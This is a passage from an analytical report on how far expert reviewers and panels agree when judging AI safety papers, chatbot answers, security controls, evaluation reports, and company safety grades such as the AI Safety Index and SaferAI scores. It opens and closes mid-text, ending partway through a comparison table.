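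Not every study finds low agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among experts who assessed applications to a European Union research programme, usually in groups of three. This may be partly because the proposals were of high quality. When nearly all scores are high, they will rarely be far apart, even if reviewers disagree about which proposal is best.

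In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked three graduate students with reviewing experience to compare pairs of machine learning proposals. In 60 pairs, one proposal came from an AI model and the other from a published paper. The students were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of these pairs, depending on whether they judged soundness, excitement or overall merit. If each student could choose either proposal or a tie, random answers would be unanimous about 11% of the time, so these results are no better than chance.

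The same students agreed more often on another 60 pairs, in which the alternative came from a model without the special training. They were unanimous on 27% to 32% of those pairs. The low figure for the first set therefore reflects how close the proposals were as well as the students' limits as raters. In the first set, the majority votes on overall merit gave each side 25 wins, with 10 ties. The proposals may have been equally good, or the students may have been unable to tell which was better.

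### The effect of a famous author

Two panels can also agree because both are responding to the author's reputation. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues published an experiment in which they sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher, and varied only which author's name, if any, appeared on it. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's.

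An ordinary duplicate review would not have revealed this gap of 42 percentage points, because both committees would have seen the same name.

NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, so reputation should have had less influence in its experiments, although reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper. Reviewers of a safety case or audit usually can't avoid knowing which company it concerns. They might accept weaker evidence from a company with a reputation for caution. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same invented safety case under different company names.

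### What carries over to AI safety

The NeurIPS results apply most directly to AI safety papers submitted to similar conferences. A second committee would probably reverse about a quarter of the decisions on those papers. Neither experiment gives separate results for safety papers, so their rate could be higher or lower.

Safety reviewers may also disagree about which risks matter. Two reviewers might agree that an experiment is well designed but disagree about its importance, because one expects AI systems to deceive their developers and the other worries mainly about criminals misusing them. The NeurIPS committees had a broadly similar problem when deciding whether papers needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on about 95.6% of papers because they left most of them unflagged,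 yet kappa was only about 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about which papers to flag. The committees were deciding only whether to send a paper to an ethics reviewer, so the result does not show how much trained safety assessors would agree on the size of a risk. It does suggest that reviewers without clear criteria will often notice different dangers.

No AI safety workshop, journal or funder appears to have published a study in which two panels judged the same submissions, or to have reported how much its evaluators' scores differed. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support AI safety work, use several evaluators, so they may already have some of the data such a study would need.

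The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) combined the opinions of six evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, in the second half of 2023. Each recommender specified how valuable additional money would be for each applicant. An algorithm then took the recommenders in turn and allocated money according to each one's priorities. The recommenders discussed the results, revised their figures and reran the algorithm, and the donors could make final adjustments. The fund says this system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion.

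Letting one enthusiastic recommender get a project approved makes sense for unusual research, because averaging would often reject a project that one person loves and five find uninteresting. But it probably also makes the results depend more on who the recommenders are. It would be a poor way to approve an AI system for release, where one enthusiastic assessor should not be able to override five worried ones.

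The same 2023 announcement also lists recommendations from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which had different recommenders and a similar pool of applicants. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for a research group called Orthogonal, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own process recommended nothing. For another group, Timaeus, the amounts were $29,400 and $426,000. These gaps may not show that the panels disagreed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took Lightspeed's amounts into account to avoid giving anyone too much, so a zero may only mean that a group already had enough money. Some groups may also have applied to only one programme.

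For safety cases, the correlation between committees' scores is a better guide than the finding that half of the accepted papers would change, because that finding depends on the conference's acceptance rate. Suppose that two panels each approve 90% of safety cases and that their scores correlate at 0.55, as at NeurIPS in 2014. If the scores follow a bell curve, the panels would reach opposite verdicts on only about 13% of cases, but each would approve about 64% of the cases that the other rejected. A company whose safety case was rejected would therefore have a good chance of getting it approved by a second panel.

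## Specialists rating the same AI answers, reports and research areas

A verdict on a safety case combines the answers to many smaller questions, some about what the document contains, such as whether the company tested for a particular danger, and some about whether the contents are good enough. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, specialists scored AI safety material on one kind of question or the other. They agreed fairly well on what a document contained, but poorly on how good or how dangerous something was.

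### Which research areas matter most

The most open question of the four was which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 research areas out of five for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

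O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Respondents rated only areas they knew, so each area received about five assessments on average. The team dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings to analyse. The average rating for each of the 15 top-ranked areas came from between 3 and 16 people.

With so few ratings, one person can change the ranking. The top area, on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25. Three people rated its importance, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third, and a 3 would have put it sixth. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a promise score based on four ratings of each kind has a standard error of about 3, while only 4.25 points separate first place from fifteenth. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as "directional".

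Ratings varied least for research on evaluation, monitoring and detection, which accounted for all five of the areas with the lowest variance. Four of those five were also in the top 15. Part of this consensus comes from the scale. Ratings that average 4.5 out of 5 must be close together because 5 is the maximum, whereas ratings that average 3 could all be 3s or be split evenly between 1 and 5. The best evidence of real consensus is for research on evaluation methods and metrics, which had the second-lowest variance of any area. Its importance averaged 4.14 among 14 raters, and its tractability averaged 4.20 among 15.

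Specialists differed most over areas that involve building safety mechanisms. Three of the ten areas with the most variance were hardware and infrastructure security topics. Specialists also disagreed about several theoretical topics, especially on tractability. They rated importance and tractability separately. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, averaged 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. A single question about priority might have made it look like a middling area, or one on which specialists disagreed.

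The survey can't show how closely a different group of specialists would agree with these ratings. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area and encouraged them to rate the areas they knew. People who choose to work on a topic probably think it matters, and a second panel recruited in the same way would share that bias. Different people also rated different areas, so a high score could mean that an area is promising or that its specialists rate generously.

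### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem by using a crossed design, in which every rater scores every item. Companies use ratings like these to train chatbots and to build filters that block unsafe answers, usually assuming that the average of several experts' ratings is close to the truth.

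The researchers wrote 90 messages that a person with a mental health problem might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. In one version of a message about drinking, the user mentions an after-work routine that has become more "elaborate", while in another they say outright that they are drinking much more. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages.

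Three certified psychiatrists then scored the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which answer. A rubric describing every score on every factor was on screen while they worked. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

The table lists the results from least to most agreement. The ICC here measures absolute agreement, so it counts as error any difference in how harshly the raters score.

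| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean score, A | Mean score, B | Mean score, C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
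| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The highest reliability for one psychiatrist was 0.295, about the same as that implied for one NeurIPS reviewer. The two harm factors, which matter most for safety, were among the least reliably rated. Any two psychiatrists gave the same score only 32% to 38% of the time.

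The ICC for boundaries is above zero, which can only happen if the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together slightly on average. The negative alpha for the same factor comes from the gap between their average scores, although Jafari and colleagues interpret it to mean that when one rater scored an answer high, the others scored it low. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, their scores would never match, whereas about half would match if someone shuffled all the scores together, so alpha would be about −1. But these raters would not have disagreed about which answers are better, because each gave all the answers the same score.

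According to the abstract, answers about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most. Jafari and colleagues calculated how far the three scores for each answer lay from their average. The typical distance was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. It was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, and lowest, at 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap of 0.137 points between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. Of the ten individual answers that caused the most disagreement, seven were about suicide or self-harm, which is stronger evidence for the abstract's claim.

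How much the psychiatrists agreed also depended on the model. Their scores for boundaries differed from their average by 0.921 points for GPT-5's answers and by 0.758 for those of Grok-4, the next most divisive model. So a developer can't assume that raters who agreed about one model will agree about its successor.

### Three clinical outlooks

The differences between the psychiatrists were partly consistent. Psychiatrist A scored higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. B and C had similar averages, 3.76 and 3.64, but differed widely on individual factors. C scored boundaries 1.4 points lower than B and both harm factors about 0.8 points higher. Correcting only for each psychiatrist's overall strictness would miss most of these differences.

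In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and usually passed answers that avoided direct harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might make someone close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances, because an answer that suits one community may be wrong for another and a chatbot has little information about the reader.

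These outlooks fit the boundaries scores well. C gave a high mark only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did this, and C gave 92% of them all a 2. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A gave a 4.

The rubric probably contributed to this split. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care when needed. No level fits an answer that recommends a doctor and avoids diagnosis but never says it comes from an AI. A and C may have scored such answers in opposite ways because they differed on what mattered. If the rubric had separate items for whether the answer said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional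 help, they might have agreed on both.

The harm scores fit the outlooks less well. On both harm scales, a 5 means no harm. Psychiatrist C gave the highest scores on both, which under the rubric means C considered the answers the least dangerous. Jafari and colleagues interpret these scores the opposite way, as a sign that C found the answers more harmful and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did. If C followed the rubric, C thought the answers were safe but cold and lacking in disclaimers. C may instead have reversed the scale, in which case some of the disagreement about harm is a scoring mistake.

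Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects "genuine framework differences" and not measurement error, but the study can't fully support this. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study can't show how much a psychiatrist's own scores would vary on a second rating. The interviews came after the scoring, and people may explain their choices more neatly than they made them. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study also can't separate the effect of an outlook from that person's other habits.

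Missing information is another likely cause of disagreement. B pointed out that raters have to imagine who is receiving an answer and may each imagine someone different. Describing the user's age, history and support would remove this source without changing anyone's clinical philosophy, but it would also make the test less like ordinary chatbot use, where the system often has none of this information.

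### Whether averaging helps

Jafari went further in a Stanford news article, *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. She said that when experts disagree, having "3, 10, or 1,000" of them makes no difference, because averaging their scores does not reveal the truth.

The study's results contradict this claim if it is about reliability. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC on every factor, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, the average ratings of ten psychiatrists would have an ICC of 0.81 for active listening, 0.70 for severity of harm and 0.49 for boundaries. With a thousand psychiatrists, the ICC would be 0.99 even for boundaries, so a second panel of that size would give nearly identical average scores.

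Averaging helps even more if the scores only have to rank the answers, because it then doesn't matter that some psychiatrists consistently score more harshly than others. A rough calculation from the published averages and coefficients suggests that these differences in harshness made up about 70% of the variation in boundaries scores. Without them, the reliability of one psychiatrist's scores would be about 0.3 instead of 0.087, and the reliability of ten psychiatrists' average scores would be about 0.8.

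But Jafari is right that a reliable average may not mean anything useful. When psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. The rubric describes a 3 as a mildly over-directive answer with a partial disclaimer, and neither psychiatrist thinks that description fits.

Whether that matters depends on how a company uses the scores. If A, B and C all prefer one answer to another, their average score will correctly favour it, even if their standards differ widely. But if the company has to decide whether an answer is safe enough to show a suicidal user, the result depends on the mix of outlooks on the panel. Jafari and colleagues make this point when they call averaging a policy choice.

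They are also sceptical that more discussion would help, because it could produce conformity or require an expert to abandon a defensible philosophy. That argument is less convincing for something like disclaimers. A company has to decide anyway whether its chatbot must say that it is an AI, and all three psychiatrists could then check answers against that rule, including any who would have chosen a different one. For suicide risk, where no simple rule will do, their suggestion to treat disagreement as a reason for extra caution or human review is more useful than averaging the ratings.

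How far these results apply beyond the three psychiatrists is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, is narrow because there were thousands of scores, but it doesn't account for which psychiatrists were chosen. With only three raters, and assuming severity is normally distributed, the standard deviation of severity among psychiatrists in general could be anywhere from about half to several times what the study found. On boundaries, A and B had similar averages, so most of the gap comes from the third psychiatrist.

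According to the Stanford article, the researchers also polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, whose opinions on safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. This makes it less likely that the three were simply unusual. But the article gives no figures for the split and doesn't state how many answers the audience rated. If they rated only one or two, the poll can't show whether psychiatrists would agree on which answers are better.

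Psychiatrists agree more on some diagnoses than on others. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the fifth edition of psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78. The clinicians in those trials could interview patients, whereas the raters in this study saw one message and one reply.

### Scoring security controls from a fixed list of files

Specialists might agree more if they had the evidence in front of them and a rubric that specified where to look. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) tested this on a small scale in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework with ATLAS Aligned*. Their method scores an AI project's security controls from 0 to 3 (strongest), then uses fixed rules to calculate how feasible various attacks would be.

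Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects for running AI models, KServe and vLLM. They could use only certain files for each control. For example, they checked whether a project required exact versions of the outside software it relied on by looking at the files that list that software. They gave a score of 0 if they found no evidence in the permitted files.

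They gave the same score 18 times out of 30 (60%) and differed by more than one level only once. Unweighted kappa was 0.41, and weighted kappa was 0.58 (linear) or 0.73 (quadratic). The quadratic figure is the best to compare with the psychiatrists' results because it is usually close to an ICC for absolute agreement. An ICC calculated from the published scores is also 0.73, more than twice the psychiatrists' best result.

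The two assessors were similarly severe, with average scores of 0.93 and 1.03. They disagreed mainly where a project described a control without showing that it was enforced. For example, a project might document vulnerability scanning but have nothing in its files that stops developers from releasing code that fails the scan. One assessor gave KServe a 0 for vulnerability scanning and the other gave it a 2. They also disagreed about checksums, which let users confirm that a file hasn't been altered, because projects don't always publish them where assessors can inspect them.

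Some disagreements came from different readings of the rubric. On incident response, the first assessor gave both projects a 1 and the second gave both a 2. On checksums, the first gave both a 1 and the second gave both a 0. Clearer criteria could probably prevent these disagreements, since each assessor seems to have applied a consistent rule.

The assessors agreed less often when at least one of them found some evidence of a control, giving the same score in only 9 of 21 cases. In the other 9 of their 18 matches, both gave a 0. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the unweighted kappa is wide, from about 0.15 to 0.67 by the approximate formula from the University of York.

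Differences of one level may affect the final results more than Huang and colleagues expect. They argue that the effect is unlikely to be large, but under their rules a 0 on a single mandatory control can be enough to put an attack in the highest feasibility category, whatever the other scores are. Seven of the 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score. When the assessors could not settle a disagreement by looking at the evidence again, the lower score stood. This is cautious, but it does not show that the lower score was right.

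The 15 controls were also the easy ones to check. The full method has 62 controls, and many of the other 47 depend on internal documents, such as supplier reviews and records of incident exercises, which public projects rarely publish. Third-party auditors with access to a company's confidential records would have to assess many controls of this kind, and no one has measured how well these auditors would agree.

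### Coding what evaluation reports contain

The narrowest question, and the one with the highest agreement, was how much detail a document gives about an evaluation. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them independent. For each of seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, annotators gave a score from 0 to 3:

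- 0: the document reports no evaluation.
- 1: it mentions one vaguely, for example by saying that the developer checks for bias.
- 2: it gives a concrete result but little about the method.
- 3: it gives enough detail for a reader to understand or reproduce the evaluation.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the items. Two of them independently scored each item in a sample of 390. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources. The paired scores were identical in 85.4% of cases and within one point in 96.2%. Only two pairs differed by the full three points.

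The pairs of annotators varied from item to item, so this agreement did not depend on a few people who had learned to think alike. The lack of information in most reports does not fully explain it either. About two-thirds of the release-report scores in the full dataset were 0, which makes exact matches more likely, but alpha corrects for this.

### Why description produces more agreement than evaluation

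| What the raters judged | Raters per item | Identical scores between two raters | Coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Quality and safety of chatbot answers (Jafari and colleagues) | 3 | 32–38% | alpha −0.20 to 0.21 |
| Strength of security controls (Huang and colleagues) | 2 | 60% | weighted kappa 0.58 or 0.73 |
| Detail of evaluation reports (Reuel and colleagues) | 2 | 85% | alpha 0.75 or 0.83 |

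This is probably because two people checking whether a report gives a test result can find the answer on the same page. Someone judging whether a chatbot's answer is safe also has to imagine the user, predict what they will do and decide how much risk is acceptable. Raters can differ at each of these steps even if they read the text the same way. The security controls fall between the two, because assessors could see what the files said but had to decide how much to trust a written promise.

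The psychiatrists' scores partly support this explanation. The psychiatrists agreed most on active listening and actionability, which can be judged largely from the text by looking for follow-up questions or specific steps. They agreed less on the likelihood and severity of harm, which require predictions. The exception is boundaries, which had the lowest agreement of all even though raters can check the text for a disclaimer. This is probably because the rubric combined that check with a judgement about what a chatbot ought to do.

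The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the question, because more varied material tends to raise the coefficients. The evaluation reports ranged from no documentation to full documentation, while the chatbot answers all came from well-known models and mostly received good scores. The psychiatrists also rated on five levels and the other raters on four. A fairer comparison, which none of these studies made, would ask the same people to read the same safety reports, first recording which tests each one describes and then judging whether those tests are adequate.

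High agreement about what companies reported also doesn't show whether their evaluations were sound, which matters more. Reuel and colleagues state that they assessed only the presence of reporting. A company that fully explains a badly chosen test can score 3, while one that runs an excellent test but publishes only the result will score 2. Annotators can therefore agree perfectly on both scores without learning which model is safer.

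An audit could still benefit from asking the two kinds of question separately. If two auditors disagree about whether a company ran a test, they can probably settle it by going back to the evidence. If they agree that it did but disagree about whether the test was good enough, the audit's readers need to know that. But organisations may prefer the descriptive questions because they produce better agreement figures. Reuel and colleagues warn that publicising gaps in reporting could encourage superficial compliance. A company graded only on what it reports could improve its grade by writing more about the same weak tests.

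## Panels that grade AI companies

Several organisations publish grades for AI companies' safety practices. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents one set of grades as a way for businesses to compare how well their AI suppliers govern themselves. These gradings are not designed to test whether a second panel would agree, so they offer only indirect evidence about reliability, and how much depends on what the graders release.

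### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a scale from A+ to F. The institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It publishes a new edition about twice a year, and the fourth came out in July 2026.

Staff at the institute first choose the indicators, which are the facts they will collect about each company. The July edition has 37, grouped into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some indicators are benchmark results, while others record, for example, whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. The staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They then arranged everything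 into a grading sheet for each domain.

Seven outside experts read the sheets and gave each company one letter grade for each domain, not for each indicator. They graded only domains that matched their expertise, so not all seven graded every domain. The sheets described absolute standards for the grades but set no weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

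The institute picks the panel, looking for experts without conflicts of interest. The panel includes both machine learning professors, such as Stuart Russell, and governance specialists. The institute publishes the reviewers' names and biographies, the evidence they read, and some of their comments without saying who made them, but it keeps their individual grades confidential.

### What the averages hide

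Without the individual grades, an outsider can't calculate an ICC, Krippendorff's alpha or any reviewer's severity. A domain average of 2.0 could come from three reviewers who all gave a C, or from three who gave an A, a C and an F. The institute also doesn't state how many reviewers graded each domain, so even a reader who guessed the spread of the grades couldn't estimate the average's precision.

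The results tables give domain averages only as letters, which hides further differences between companies. According to the institute, OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but the tables show OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all with a C+. Z.ai ranks 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud overall, although the two Chinese companies have the same letter in five domains and Alibaba Cloud has the better one in the sixth, governance. Z.ai's higher rank must come from score differences within the letter grades.

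In their comments, reviewers sometimes disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A reviewer who treats a lack of evidence as a failure would presumably give a lower grade than one who treats it as missing data, but the comments don't show whether that happened.

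Comparisons between domains are less reliable than comparisons between companies, because they depend on which reviewers graded each domain. The institute says the industry is weakest in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Harsher reviewers in that domain could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since Anthropic received a D+ there and a B+ for information sharing, two grade points higher.

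The reviewers could all make the same errors because they read sheets that the same staff prepared, mostly from what companies had chosen to disclose. Publishing every reviewer's grades would not reveal these shared errors.

### How much the gaps could mean

The institute doesn't publish how much its reviewers' grades vary, so this example uses an assumed figure. Suppose each of the seven reviewers gives every company one overall grade, and their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the distance between a C and a B-. The average of seven grades then has a standard error of 0.7 / √7, or about 0.26 points, which is the typical distance between one panel's average and the average that all suitable experts would give.

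Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points. If the errors in their two averages were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.26, or 0.37, almost as large as the lead itself. But the same reviewers probably graded both companies, so, as in a crossed design, differences in their severity don't affect the gap. The formula that allows for this is:

standard error of the difference = 0.7 × √(2(1 − r) / 7)

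where r is the correlation between the reviewers' grades for one company and their grades for the other. The table shows how often a second panel of seven would reverse the order of two companies, assuming that the published gap is the true one and that errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | Reversals with a gap of 0.38 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Reversals with a gap of 0.01 (Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) |
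|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.37 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 8% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 1% | 48% |

Anthropic's lead could be fairly uncertain or quite secure, depending on a correlation, r, that only the institute can calculate. If reviewers who favour Anthropic tend to mark OpenAI down, r is negative and the lead is less certain than in any row. The odds on the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are close to 50/50 in every row.

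A second panel would be less likely to reverse larger gaps. Google DeepMind, in third place, is 0.69 points ahead of Meta in fourth, which is 2.6 standard errors assuming a correlation of 0.5. Mistral's last place is less certain, because DeepSeek is only 0.14 points ahead. Under the same assumptions, a second panel would reverse those two about 30% of the time. That is probably an overestimate, because Mistral got an F in five domains, and reviewers can't differ by much when nearly all of them give the lowest grade.

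Each domain also had its own set of reviewers, which complicates the real calculation. If four people graded each domain and their errors were unrelated across domains, the standard error of a company's overall score would be 0.7 / √24, or 0.14. If instead each reviewer was equally harsh in every domain, averaging the domains would reduce the error much less.

### Comparing two editions

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), is the closest thing to a repeated measurement. Eight companies appear in both editions.

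| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.96, almost entirely because the top three companies score well above the rest. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.14. Those five were within 0.19 points of one another in December, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Meta then rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

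Neither figure measures reliability properly. Between editions, the companies' practices changed, the institute added two indicators on current harms, and xAI stopped answering the survey. These changes could lower the correlation even if the panel graded reliably. But most of the reviewers were the same people, and their opinions probably carried over, so a new panel might have agreed less with the December grades.

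Keeping most of the panel makes editions easier to compare, since a consistently harsh reviewer lowers the scores in both. But replacing one of seven reviewers with someone who grades 0.7 points lower would reduce every company's average by 0.1. A drop of only 0.03 points moved OpenAI from a C+ to a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3 in the published grades. The July report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its tables but as a C+ in its text.

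### Why reviewers set their own weights

The institute sets no fixed weights, so that experts can emphasise whatever they consider most critical. One advantage is that an expert can decide that a company's terrible record on whistleblowers makes its excellent published policies almost worthless, whereas fixed weights could let the policies make up for the record. Something similar seems to have happened to Meta, whose reasonable whistleblowing policy counted for less because the company actively enforces an agreement that stops people from criticising it. The institute also gives reviewers summaries of relevant laws in China, the European Union and several American states, but tells them to treat these as background and not as a rubric.

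Two reviewers can agree on every fact and still give different overall grades if they weight the criteria differently. Suppose both would give an imaginary company an A for its legal structure, a B for publishing its whistleblowing policy, a C for the policy's quality and an F for its record. A reviewer who weights the four equally would give the company 2.25, a C, while one who puts half the weight on the record and splits the rest equally would give it 1.5, a D+.

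If reviewers also graded each indicator, it would be possible to tell this sort of disagreement from one about the evidence. This would take more of their time, but they could keep their discretion over the final grade.

The institute acknowledges "an inherent tension" between this discretion and consistency across panellists and domains. It also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that the panel can't cover every relevant speciality. The other limitations it lists mostly concern validity. It can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume official reports are true, and it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Its indicators may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

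### Mistral's objection

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the report's framework does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

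Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as whether a company prevents users from disabling a model's safeguards through further training. That is very hard to do once people have their own copy of the model. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral got an F in both domains. Giving the affected indicators less weight would probably not have changed its overall grade much.

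Not answering the survey also has drawbacks, because it leaves reviewers with less evidence and because answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Answering is a reasonable measure of a company's openness with the institute, but it is weak evidence about whether the company's models are dangerous.

The objection is about validity, so more agreement among reviewers would not answer it.

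### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, gives its graders much less discretion. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each with a checklist and a fixed weight. One criterion, for example, is whether a company has defined, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept for each type of danger. Graders score each criterion at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The criteria belong to four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

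Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria, which come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, as an aspirational benchmark. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a company is worse than most of its competitors.

One SaferAI researcher gave the initial scores for three dimensions, and a second did so for governance. Two others then reviewed every score for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team repeated this until "disagreements were minimal". Because no two researchers scored the same dimension independently, an agreement statistic can't be calculated. The review probably caught mistakes, but people who have already seen a score tend to stay close to it. The final scores also don't show how much the team disagreed at the start.

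The two first scorers graded different criteria, so differences in their strictness are hard to separate from differences between dimensions. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 75% for governance, compared with 39% to 54% for the other dimensions. Companies may be better at governance, or its scorer may have been more generous. The median company got 20% for governance and 16% to 21% for the other dimensions, which gives no sign that the governance scorer was generous overall.

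The team can also share a bias. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company that came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, but a check by people from the same organisation could easily miss any favouritism.

Readers can still check SaferAI's scores more easily than the Index's grades. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. The reasons run to more than 100,000 words and include quotations from the frameworks. A second team could score a random sample from the original documents, without seeing SaferAI's scores, to find out how closely the two sets agree and which criteria cause the most disagreement. Stelling and colleagues expect some disagreement, for instance over whether a passage "partially" addresses a criterion (25%) or "moderately" addresses it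 (50%).

If all the criteria had the same weight, one such disagreement that moved a score from 25% to 50% would raise a company's total by about 0.4 percentage points. But only one point separates Meta from Google DeepMind, so about three disagreements in the same direction could reverse their order.

### Whether the two rankings match

The Index uses SaferAI's four dimensions as the indicators for its safety frameworks domain, and SaferAI also supplied evidence for that domain. The Index's reviewers do all of its scoring, so comparing the two sets of grades is a rough test of how much different people agree about similar material. The Index's December 2025 edition is the fairest one to compare, because SaferAI assessed the frameworks available in October 2025.

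| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

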